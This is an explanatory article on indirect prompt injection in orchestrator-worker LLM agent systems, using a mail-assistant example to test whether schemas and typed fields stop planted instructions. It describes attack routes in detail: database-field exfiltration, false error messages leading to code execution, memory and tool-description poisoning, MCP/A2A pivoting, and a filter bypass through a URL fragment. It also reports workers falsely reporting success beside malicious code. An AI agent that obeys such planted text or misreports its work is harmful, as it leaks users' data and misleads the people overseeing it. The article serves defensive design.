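# Orchestrator-Worker LLM Agent Systems: Do Typed Task and Result Objects Contain Injected Instructions?

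## Orchestrators, workers and injected instructions

In an orchestrator-worker system, one language-model agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns each part to another agent, the worker, and combines the results. Developers use the pattern for jobs such as changing many files in a program or searching many sources. Workers often read material that outsiders wrote, such as emails, web pages and bug reports, and an outsider can plant instructions in it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If a worker's model follows a planted instruction, or copies it into a report to the orchestrator, the outsider's text can begin to steer a system that acts with the user's permissions. Instead of prose, many designers have their agents exchange typed objects, which are short records with named fields and a set type for each field. The protection these records give depends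 on what the fields can hold and which tools act on them.

### Agents, tools and the context window

A large language model takes in text and generates more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, instructions for how it should behave, and tools, which are outside functions it can use to act.

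The developer gives the model a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, with arguments such as a search term or an address, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far. The model then continues from the longer text, and this loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a preset limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems like this, where the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for systems where ordinary code fixes the path in advance.

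A model's context window is the text it can draw on at any moment. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The window holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tool calls, and in some current models it can hold a million tokens. Earlier turns normally stay there in full. Unless the developer has arranged to clear old tool results, an email that an agent opened in its second step is therefore still there in its twentieth, when the agent picks a recipient for a message.

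### Why data can act as an instruction

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms of joined strings. The developer writes a prompt *p*, such as "fix the problems in this bug report". The software appends the data *d*, here the report itself, and the model *F* computes *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Nothing prevents *d* from containing a command. In the paper's example, the report describes a real flaw but also contains a request for an extra file that would serve as a back door, and the model's reply starts with that file.

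SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by giving the user's text a slot that the database engine never executes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such slot. His example is a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can manipulate into using its privileges.

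Developers wrap text in role tags that mark it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of a passage's role follows its tag. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b, where the style of the text overrode the tags. Passages written in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

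The same probes predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test of six OpenAI models, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on five models and 26% on the sixth. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. These models were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, although all of them take their input as a single stream of text.

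### Calling a worker and handing over to it

In the orchestrator-workers pattern, as Anthropic defines it, the orchestrator determines the subtasks from each request rather than in advance, delegates them to workers and merges their answers. It sends each worker a structured message called a task object, and the worker returns another called a result object. A worker usually has its own context window and tools, so it can read forty emails while the orchestrator's window receives only the result object. This saves space and lets a designer control what reaches the orchestrator by restricting what the result object can contain.

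OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two ways of bringing in a specialist agent. The main agent can call the specialist as a tool, keeping control and writing the final answer itself, or it can hand the conversation over to the specialist, which then replies to the user directly. A handoff does not require a result object, and the specialist may inherit the conversation so far, including any hostile text in it, unless the developer filters the history. Typed task and result objects fit most naturally when the orchestrator calls the worker as a tool.

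*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as a tree in which the user communicates only with the root agent, and every other agent has one parent, which it treats as its user. This matters for injection because a worker gives the task object a user's authority, regardless of where the orchestrator got the text in it.

### A mail assistant

The following example is adapted from an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A user tells a mail assistant, "Tell Julie which suppliers are late." The orchestrator has no mail tools and can only call two workers. The Reader can search and read the inbox but cannot send anything, and the Sender can send mail but cannot open the inbox. One supplier, Halden, has emailed to say that a delivery will be late. The delay is real, but the email also contains an instruction for whoever processes it to send the list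 of late suppliers to an outside address.

The orchestrator begins with a task object for the Reader:

```json
{
  "action": "find_late_suppliers",
  "max_emails": 50,
  "request": "Find suppliers who say a delivery will be late."
}
```

The Reader returns one result object for each late supplier. Square brackets stand in for the attacker's words:

```json
{
  "supplier": "halden",
  "days_late": 6,
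  "note": "Kiln repair, new date 14 May. [planted sentence]"
}
```

The orchestrator then writes a task object for the Sender:

```json
{
  "action": "send_email",
  "recipient": "julie",
  "body": "Halden is 6 days late. Kiln repair, new date 14 May. [planted sentence]"
}
```

Each object has two closed fields and one free-text field. A closed field accepts only a number, a true/false value, or an item from a list the designer fixed in advance. Here, `supplier` must be a name on the company's supplier list, and `recipient` must be a name in its address book. The free-text fields (`request`, `note` and `body`) accept any wording.

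The Reader could pass on the planted sentence just by copying it, as a faithful summariser might, without obeying it. The sentence then reached the Sender in a message from its own "user", and the Sender had a tool that can write to any address. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran, the user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent in the Sender's position sent her the Slack message, but it also emailed the summary to the attacker's address. In the mail assistant, the `recipient` field would still contain `julie` during such an attack. The field records the orchestrator's intended recipient but does not limit where the tool can send mail.

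### What a schema can check

The objects above use JSON, a plain-text format in which curly brackets enclose named fields and their values. A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields an object must have and what each may contain. For the Reader's result object, with a supplier list of three, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"enum": ["halden", "northfield", "osprey"]},
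    "days_late": {"type": "integer"},
    "note": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "days_late", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word `enum` introduces a fixed list of permitted values, and the last line forbids any field the schema does not name. In schema validation, a program checks a finished object against the schema and rejects it if, for example, `days_late` holds the word "six".

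Structured output enforces the schema earlier, while the model is generating the text. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) explains the usual technique. Software compiles the schema into a grammar or a finite state machine, which tracks the output so far, and at every step it masks the tokens that would break the schema. The model picks from the remaining tokens. In the mail assistant, once the model has written `"supplier": "`, the mask leaves only tokens that continue one of the three names. After `"days_late":` it leaves the characters of a whole number. After `"note": "` it leaves practically the whole vocabulary, because almost any text makes a valid string, so a planted sentence passes through as easily as the news about the kiln.

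The technique generally makes outputs fit the schema. Chavan ran five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints, all outputs did. Commercial services have some documented gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a refusal or a reply cut off at the length limit may not match the schema, and that a value from a fixed list may be capitalized differently. Anthropic's feature also does not enforce numerical ranges, so a `days_late` of -4,000,000 would count as valid, whereas OpenAI's *Structured outputs* supports a minimum and a maximum for most models. OpenAI also keeps an older "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. The receiving program should therefore still validate each object, and check ranges itself where the service cannot.

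### Valid and wrong

None of these checks tests whether a value is true. OpenAI cautions that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model may invent values to fill a schema when the input is unrelated to it.

Output that fits a schema can still contain many wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned value with a verified answer. Schema compliance was nearly perfect, but the best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. One model listed a man's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error that a schema validator could not catch. The test is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American", and the researchers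 switched off the models' reasoning where they could. They also work for a vendor whose own model is in the ranking. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports a similar result for PDF documents. In one subject area, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

Chavan reports a case similar to the mail assistant, in which the task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Another model produced both calls with every parameter present and received a perfect score, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

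Those models made errors without being attacked, but an attacker can choose the error. Halden could falsely write that it is on time, and the Reader would report a `days_late` of 0, which is valid but false. Halden could also plant its sentence, and the `note` would then be a valid string containing a command. The false value misleads the user about one supplier, while the command can trigger an action that nobody requested.

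### Three measures under one name

Discussions of "structured agents" tend to run together three measures that a designer can adopt separately.

Giving agents separate tools limits what a hijacked model can do. The Reader cannot send mail because the software gives it no tool for sending, and no wording in an email can change that. However, this separation does not restrict what the Reader writes to other agents.

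A fixed message format, such as JSON with a schema, controls the structure of the messages agents exchange. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, built an email system with a reader agent and an actor agent, much like the Reader and Sender here. They treated the split in tools and the JSON format as separate mechanisms and tested each without the other on the same set of attacks. The split in tools was far more effective. Their format includes a free-text summary of the email's body, which they identify as a place where a manipulated model can leave instructions for the next agent.

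Restricting fields to closed types limits what they can contain. Jacob and colleagues allow only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a preset list to pass from the agent that reads untrusted data to the agent that selects actions, because, they argue, an attacker can't write a command with such values. Under this rule, the mail assistant would have to drop `note` or keep its text away from every model that can act. Halden's false delivery date would still get through, but Jacob and colleagues exclude that kind of deception from their threat model.

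A single agent that reads mail, sends mail and answers in JSON has a fixed format, but neither separate tools nor closed types. Two agents with separate tools can exchange ordinary prose. Closed types need a fixed format, but a fixed format can consist entirely of free text. The term "type safe" can obscure this. Anthropic uses it to advertise its structured outputs, which it illustrates with a schema for extracting a sales enquiry from an email. The schema has four fields: a name, an email address, the plan that interests the customer, and whether the customer asked for a demonstration. The last field must be true or false, but the other three are plain strings, so the plan field could hold an injected command as easily as the word "Enterprise".

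## Finding the routes an injected instruction can take between agents

Before choosing which fields to close, a designer needs to know where outside text can enter the system and which tools it can reach from there. In the mail assistant, the obvious route runs from Halden's email through the Reader and the orchestrator to the Sender. Researchers have also moved planted instructions through error messages, saved preferences and the descriptions an orchestrator uses to pick its workers, so a check on incoming email would not cover all of these routes.

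### Drawing the map

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a multi-agent system as a directed graph, where each point is an agent and each arrow carries one agent's output to another. For a security review, it helps to add points for everything else that holds text, such as the mailbox, any stored memory or files, and the list of workers with their descriptions. An arrow then stands for any way text gets into a model's context window.

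For each arrow, the reviewer notes who can write the text, which fields carry it, and what the receiving agent's tools can do. A route is a chain of arrows that starts at something an outsider can write and ends at a tool with an effect that matters, such as sending mail. The security firm Trail of Bits gives a checklist in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* that also covers which agents share memory, whether the graph contains loops, and how a weak agent could get a stronger one to act for it.

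For the mail assistant, the map has six kinds of arrow:

| Route | How outside text gets in | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Content to worker | The Reader opens Halden's email | What the Reader searches for and reports |
| Worker result to orchestrator | The Reader copies or paraphrases the email in `note` | Which worker the orchestrator calls next, and for what |
| Orchestrator task to next worker | The orchestrator puts the note in `body` | What the Sender sends, and to whom |
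| Error messages | The email imitates a technical fault, which the Reader reports | How the orchestrator tries to get round the fault |
| Shared memory or files | An agent saves something from the email for later | Requests made weeks afterwards |
| Names and descriptions | An outside supplier describes its own worker or tool | Which worker gets the job |

The mail assistant has no memory yet, and the company wrote both workers' descriptions itself. The last two rows still belong on the map because adding a memory later would open a new route without changing any field in the task and result objects.

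### From a database field to an outside address

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) followed the first three arrows from end to end. Their orchestrator had two workers, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent email. The database held a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The query worker could open the private table only when a privileged user was asking, so an unprivileged attacker could not get the numbers by requesting them.

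The attacker instead put an instruction in the public table's text column for department names. When a privileged user later asked which department Mark worked in, the query worker read the instruction along with the answer. It fetched the social security numbers and told the orchestrator to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator turned this into a task for the email worker, which sent the numbers. The access control did not fail, since the user was entitled to the data. A Reader that obeyed Halden's email could do something similar by searching the inbox for other suppliers' prices and copying them into `note`.

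The query worker found the planted text in a table, but the email worker received it as an order from the orchestrator, which it treats as its user. This gain in authority is known as boundary laundering.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that did not, and made 3,000 runs on each of five models. They report the expected number of user queries per successful leak, averaged over the attacks:

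| Model | Queries per leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one setting, no leaks in the others |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks |

The ranges cover three database sizes and both versions of the attacks. Knowing the database's structure helped the attacker only a little. Even one leak in 500 queries is a poor result for a company, because a firm with 100 employees could make that many queries within five days, as the researchers point out.

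Claude Sonnet 4 did worse as an orchestrator when its workers ran a different model. With GPT-4.1 mini as the workers, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. With the models swapped, a leak took at least 84 queries, and in most settings nothing leaked. Naik and colleagues explain that the weaker worker paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text that reached the orchestrator didn't look suspicious. This result suggests that a worker that summarises can disguise hostile text instead of filtering it out.

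Sonnet 4's record of never complying also depended on what the attacker asked for. In a variant without the email worker, the attacker planted an instruction to write the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. Sonnet 4 complied about once in 78 runs on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. The researchers suspect that its training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular.

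The agents in OMNI-LEAK exchanged prose, so the experiment does not test typed messages. But the attack entered through a field in a structured record, and the database accepted it because the column took any text. A column limited to the names of the company's departments would have rejected it.

### Why a false error message works

Triedman and colleagues attacked three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the simplest attack, the user asks the system to show a file's contents. The file contains what looks like an access error, with a note that the file can be opened only by running it as a program. The file-reading worker reports the problem, the orchestrator tells the code-running worker to run the file, and the attacker gains remote control of the machine.

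In the main test, the user asked about a web page, which led the system to download such a file. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models with three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, running each combination ten times. On average, the attack succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the toolkit and how it coordinated its agents. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time. The averages are approximate, since the paper gives one as 58% although all four models included in it scored at least 60%.

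The clearest comparison comes from systems built on GPT-4o, which never ran the malicious program when the researchers asked outright but ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came as a false error. The comparison is less informative for the Gemini models because they complied with the direct request about 40% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues explain the gap by separating data (what a worker found) from metadata (the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide the next step). An orchestrator has to act on metadata to be useful, for example by trying another way when a file will not open. An ordinary injection stands out because its instruction is unrelated to the user's request, while a false error presents the harmful action as the way to finish the job. The false error also reaches the orchestrator as a worker's report on its own task, which the orchestrator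 usually cannot check against another source.

Agents encountered both kinds of planted text in material they read, so the experiment does not show that passing through a worker is enough for an injection to succeed. Much of the effect must come from the wording. The researchers class their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection. Trail of Bits calls it a variant, which seems the better description, since the attacker still plants an instruction in content and waits for an agent to read it.

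Taking the choice of the next worker away from the orchestrator did not help. In an AutoGen mode where the agents take turns in a preset order, the web attack succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. Each agent could still see part of what the others had done.

Some workers recognised the danger but didn't stop it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding worker wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the worker to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding worker refused to write the attack. The file-reading worker then wrote an attack itself and warned in a comment not to execute it, but a third agent executed it. A result object that can hold only "success" or "failure" would lose warnings like these.

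In the mail assistant, Halden's email could imitate a notice from the mail system, claiming that an attachment will open only after someone forwards it to a certain address. The Reader's result schema has no field for technical problems, so the developer might let the Reader report them as plain text outside the schema. The injected instruction can then get through in such a report, even if every field in the result object is closed.

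GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The underlying difficulty is harder to remove through training, because an orchestrator that ignored its workers' error reports would perform poorly.

### Memory, files and loops

In July 2025 Trail of Bits reproduced this kind of hijack in small demonstration systems built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The basic system has an orchestrator, a worker that browses the web and a worker that runs code. The firm gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that a route exists but not how often it works.

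One route uses memory. The user has the web worker visit a page, and the worker saves an instruction from that page as if it were the user's preference. The instruction is to pass any code it finds to the code worker without asking. Later the user asks about a page on birds that happens to contain code, and the web worker hands the code over. A filter checking the second page for the instruction would miss it, because the system had already stored it in memory. Poisoned memory was also among four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

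The mail assistant might keep notes in memory on how each supplier likes to do business. If the Reader could write to that memory, Halden's email might add a new "preferred address" for confirmations. The Sender could use that address a month later when answering a request unrelated to late deliveries. Trail of Bits recommends limiting memory to values fixed in advance, as in a weather assistant that can remember only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". This applies the rule of closed types to storage instead of messages.

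Loops make the origin of text harder to trace. In another demonstration, the code worker can publish web pages and the web worker can visit them. A hostile page gets the code worker to create a second page. The web worker then reads the second page and saves a harmful preference from it, so the instruction's immediate source is a page the system made.

In a third demonstration, a separate model call checks web content for attacks. The attacker gets past it by putting the instruction in the web address, after the # sign. The check is designed on the assumption that hostile text comes only from pages, so it never examines the address. This omission is equivalent to leaving an arrow off the map.

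Shared files can be a route even when no agent has a reason to open them. Triedman and colleagues asked an AutoGen system to describe one harmless file in a folder that also held several of their attack files. The system finished the task, then explored the folder and ran one of the attack files. If the Reader saved attachments to a folder that other workers could open, Halden would not need to get anything into `note`.

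### Names and descriptions

An orchestrator picks a worker or tool by its name and description, which are in its context window before any task begins. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs called MCP servers. Each server provides the descriptions of its own tools.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used a tool's description to inject instructions. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts how a malicious server offered a tool that supplied a random fact of the day. After the user had accepted the tool, the server changed its description to include instructions about another tool, the user's genuine WhatsApp connection. The agent then used that connection, which the user had already approved, to send the user's message history to the attacker's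 number. Typed results would not have caught this, because the instructions were in the tool's description.

Agents can advertise themselves to each other in the same way. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for delegating tasks between agents, each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities. The security company LevelBlue described how a dishonest agent can use its card to win all the tasks. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found a related weakness in the MCP specification, which gives a client no way to verify the permissions a server claims to have.

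In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues measured how much a worker's displayed identity matters. They built 16 systems from eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and passes their messages). In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator could consult four workers. One had a risky goal, such as following an attack hidden in the task, and the other three served the user. The researchers could change a worker's label without changing the model behind it.

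Orchestrators favoured workers that appeared to belong to their own model family. They obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the group of available workers also changes with the label in the paper's paired examples.

The researchers also looked at runs in which another worker contradicted the risky advice. On average across the 16 systems, the orchestrator still acted on the advice in 72.0% of these runs. Such runs were uncommon. Out of 27,826 valid runs, the researchers counted 760 in which the risky worker kept its authority after being contradicted. More often, no worker objected, and 48.8% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence even when the orchestrator consulted all four workers.

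Mao and colleagues tried countermeasures with one model, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harm to the final workspace rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased that harm under all three, and the researchers think the proof made orchestrators rely more on the labels. An orchestrator can use verified identity to establish which worker sent a message, but a genuine Reader can still pass on Halden's sentence.

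### Injections crossing between MCP and A2A

In October 2026 several outlets reported that injected instructions could travel between agents over these two protocols. They drew on the work of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher. Antipov (2026) titled his report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust relationships").

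The idea goes back to a May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), which argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. In June, Mohiuddin, under the name Syed, submitted a draft with a fuller account to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), sets out the attack in steps. An injected instruction enters content that an agent reads. The agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task because it trusts the first agent. The second agent then deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

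The draft describes this chain but doesn't measure how often it works. Its tests cover a narrower flaw, in which an MCP server fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who controls the agent can use this flaw to reach a company's internal systems. The author ran his scanner on purpose-built test servers and leaves testing on real deployments to future work.

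Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Mohiuddin found the narrower flaw in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it. Google's version had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against a list of permitted domains, while a related tool fetched any address it received. The coverage does not describe anyone exploiting these vulnerabilities.

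Neither the preprint's summary nor the draft compares structured messages with free text, so they can't show whether structure slows an injection down. The flaws do show that structure is not enough, because MCP and A2A messages are already structured JSON, and a string field can hold a malicious address as easily as a legitimate one. Syed's remedy is to check the address a name resolves to at the moment of connection, and again after every redirect. Antipov adds that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, even when the agents are their own.

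### Incidents and demonstrations in deployed products

Almost all of the evidence above comes from laboratories, but there are signs that attackers are trying injections in the field. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point, a security company, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded or involved more than one agent.

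CloudSEK, another security vendor, calls a September 2025 incident the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. Someone had put a back door into the postmark-mcp software package. The back door was malicious code rather than malicious text, so a schema on the messages between agents would not have addressed it.

The closest case to an orchestrator-worker attack in a real product is a researcher's demonstration in Now Assist, ServiceNow's platform for AI agents. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported that Now Assist grouped agents into teams by default and let them discover one another. An instruction planted where a weak agent would read it could make that agent recruit a more powerful one. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features on, and The Hacker News (2025) lists possible results including copying sensitive data, changing records and gaining higher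 privileges. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, said it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI.

AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such agents, but most of its advice is about settings. It recommends having a person supervise powerful agents, turning off the option that lets them act without approval, and keeping agents with different duties in separate teams. The mail assistant relies on the Reader having no tool for sending mail. If the Reader could discover and call the Sender directly, Halden's instruction could reach the Sender without passing through the orchestrator or any typed object the designer had put in its path.

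## Deciding what each agent may see and do

For each agent on the map, a designer decides what text enters its context window and which tools it can call. The mail assistant divides reading and sending between two workers, but its designer must also decide how much of the user's conversation each worker sees and which other tools it can call. If the designer doesn't choose, the product's defaults apply, and some products copy the whole conversation, or nearly every tool, from one agent to the next.

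### What a worker receives and returns

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because its documentation lists everything a worker starts with. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the workers are called subagents, and they normally begin with a fresh context window that leaves out the main conversation. Delegation takes four steps:

1. The orchestrator writes a task message. In the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents on the same software, Anthropic describes this message as the only content that a developer passes from parent to worker.
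2. The software opens a new context window. It adds the worker's own standing instructions, details such as the working folder, and the task message. It also loads the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any "skills" (reusable instructions) that the developer has listed for this worker.
3. The worker calls its tools, and the results accumulate in its own window.
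4. The worker writes a final message. The software returns this message to the orchestrator and leaves the tool calls and their results behind.

The second step adds text that no task object controls. If an outsider gets a change into the project's instruction files, the software will load it into most new workers, whatever the orchestrator writes. Two built-in research workers skip these files, and a developer can stop most of the files from loading into any other worker. A worker that has a tool for messaging other agents also starts with a list of their names. AppOmni warned about this kind of agent discovery in Now Assist.

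Claude Code scans a subagent's final message before the orchestrator reads it. The scan inserts a backslash into text that imitates the software's own messages or the start of a new turn, and it puts a warning line above reports that imitate those messages or mention permission settings. It deletes nothing and doesn't check whether the text is malicious, so Halden's request to send a list to an outside address, written in ordinary English, would pass unmarked. A header also tells the orchestrator that instructions inside the report carry no authority from the user. The header is meant to counter boundary laundering, but it depends on the model following the label, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can override its label. Anthropic cautions that the scan "isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach".

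### What products pass on by default

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a handoff shows the new agent the entire previous conversation by default, though developers can change this with an input filter. An agent called as a tool instead runs nested inside the tool call. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes a similar distinction for agents that share a configuration file. The `transfer_task` tool delegates a subtask and collects the result, while the `handoff` tool lets another agent continue the conversation with the user.

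| Mechanism | What the new agent sees | Who continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | The task message and standing project text | The main agent |
| Claude Code fork | The whole conversation | The main agent |
| OpenAI agent as tool | The input of a tool call | The main agent |
| OpenAI handoff | The whole conversation, unless filtered | The specialist |
| Docker `transfer_task` | A subtask | The delegating agent |
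| Docker `handoff` | The live conversation | The receiving agent |

Adding a typed message to a handoff doesn't change what the new agent sees. OpenAI's example of a handoff with typed input has one string field, `reason`, which the developer can log. The conversation still goes to the new agent alongside it. The filter in OpenAI's *Handoffs* works on the earlier input and the items the run generated before the handoff. If the Reader handed over to the Sender without a filter, the Sender could receive Halden's email in full, even if every field in the typed message were closed.

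A fork in Claude Code is a worker that starts with a copy of the conversation so far and has the same instructions and tools as the main agent. Forks are on by default in recent versions, and the model can start one without being asked. A fork can reuse text the model has already processed, so it costs less than a fresh worker that needs the same background. But if the main agent has read a hostile page, every fork it starts afterwards will contain that page. A developer can block forks with a single deny rule in the settings.

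### Tools and permissions that a worker inherits

A worker that starts with a fresh context can still have many tools. In Claude Code, a worker whose definition has no `tools` field inherits nearly every tool the main agent has, including those from outside MCP servers. If the definition includes the field, the worker gets only the tools listed there. Anthropic notes that an unlisted tool isn't in the worker's session, so the model works without it and no permission prompt appears.

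A misspelled field name can undo this restriction. Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise and reports no error in the session, so a definition with `tool` instead of `tools` would give the worker the full inherited set. Giving a worker persistent memory can also widen its access, because Claude Code then automatically enables tools for reading, writing and editing files. The developer therefore has to check the running worker's tools as well as its definition.

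A tool's name can also understate its power. Bash runs shell commands, which can write files unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents it. Yet Anthropic describes one of its example workers, "safe-researcher", as unable to write files, even though it has Bash as well as three tools for reading and searching files.

Another of Anthropic's examples restricts Bash with a script that rejects database commands containing words such as "INSERT" and "DELETE". The documentation gives two versions of the script, and only the second blocks "REPLACE" and "MERGE". A read-only database account would be a firmer limit, since it does not depend on the script's author anticipating every command.

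Permission modes, which control when the software asks a person before acting, can also pass from parent to child. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically, Claude Code applies that mode to the worker and ignores any stricter one in the worker's definition. Approvals can also pass from worker to parent, because when a background worker asks for permission and the user gives an answer that lasts beyond that one call, the answer applies to the whole session, including the main agent. A user who approved the Reader's request to open attachments for the rest of the session would also be approving it for the orchestrator.

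### What withholding context and tools can prevent

Withholding the orchestrator's context from a worker limits what the worker can leak if it is hijacked. Suppose the user told the mail assistant, earlier in the conversation, the highest price the company would pay Halden. If the Reader starts with a copy of the conversation and then follows an instruction in Halden's email, it can put that price in its `note`. A Reader that starts with a fresh context can't reveal the price because it doesn't have it.

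Hiding the earlier conversation from a worker does not protect data the worker can fetch itself. The Reader needs access to the inbox, which may contain other suppliers' prices. In OMNI-LEAK, the query worker obtained the social security numbers with its own database tool.

Withholding tools limits what a hijacked worker can do, but the designer also has to consider tools that can send data out less obviously than email. A web-fetching tool sends the URL it is given to an outside server, and a worker can put private data in that URL. Background workers in Claude Code keep their web-fetching tool unless the developer removes it.

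Neither measure stops the hijack. The Reader has to read Halden's email, so the planted sentence will be in its context window no matter how little else is there. The Reader also has to return a result, so it can return a false `days_late` or a poisoned `note` even with only the tools it needs.

### When a spawned agent inherits too much

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines these problems mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. OpenClaw can start a worker with a copy of the parent's chat history and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's login credentials. By default, the worker also gets every tool except four that manage sessions.

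The researchers treat an agent's memory as a set. If a parent agent's memory contains a planted instruction and the software copies that entire memory when the parent starts a child agent, the child receives the instruction too. If every later agent also receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one injection in the root agent reaches all of its descendants. If the software copies only a selected part of the parent's memory, the child receives the instruction only when that part contains it.

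To demonstrate the copying, they told the main agent to read a file aloud whenever the word "popcorn" came up, then had it start a worker only to tell jokes about history. When they said the word to the worker, it read out the file, including text they had added after the worker started. This shows that behaviour carries over from the main agent to a worker. Because the rule was harmless and came from the user, the demonstration doesn't show how often the main agent would adopt a planted rule.

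Their other demonstrations concern control over tools, files and other agents. On the researchers' instructions, one worker made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start again at every login. The researchers had turned on command-line access, which was not part of the default setup, but the framework then did not limit that access according to the worker's role. Another worker shut down a sibling that was tracking the price of Bitcoin because someone told it to. In a third case, the main agent certified a file as safe while a worker was changing it, which is a known hazard in any software where two processes share a file.

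Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five more companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, but give no success rates. They attribute the results to the framework. That seems right for copied memory and unrestricted tools, because the software copies the memory and grants the tools before the model generates anything. They also examined two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, that start workers from a prompt written for their role. This limits contamination to what the parent puts in the prompt, but neither framework formally ties a worker's tools to its role.

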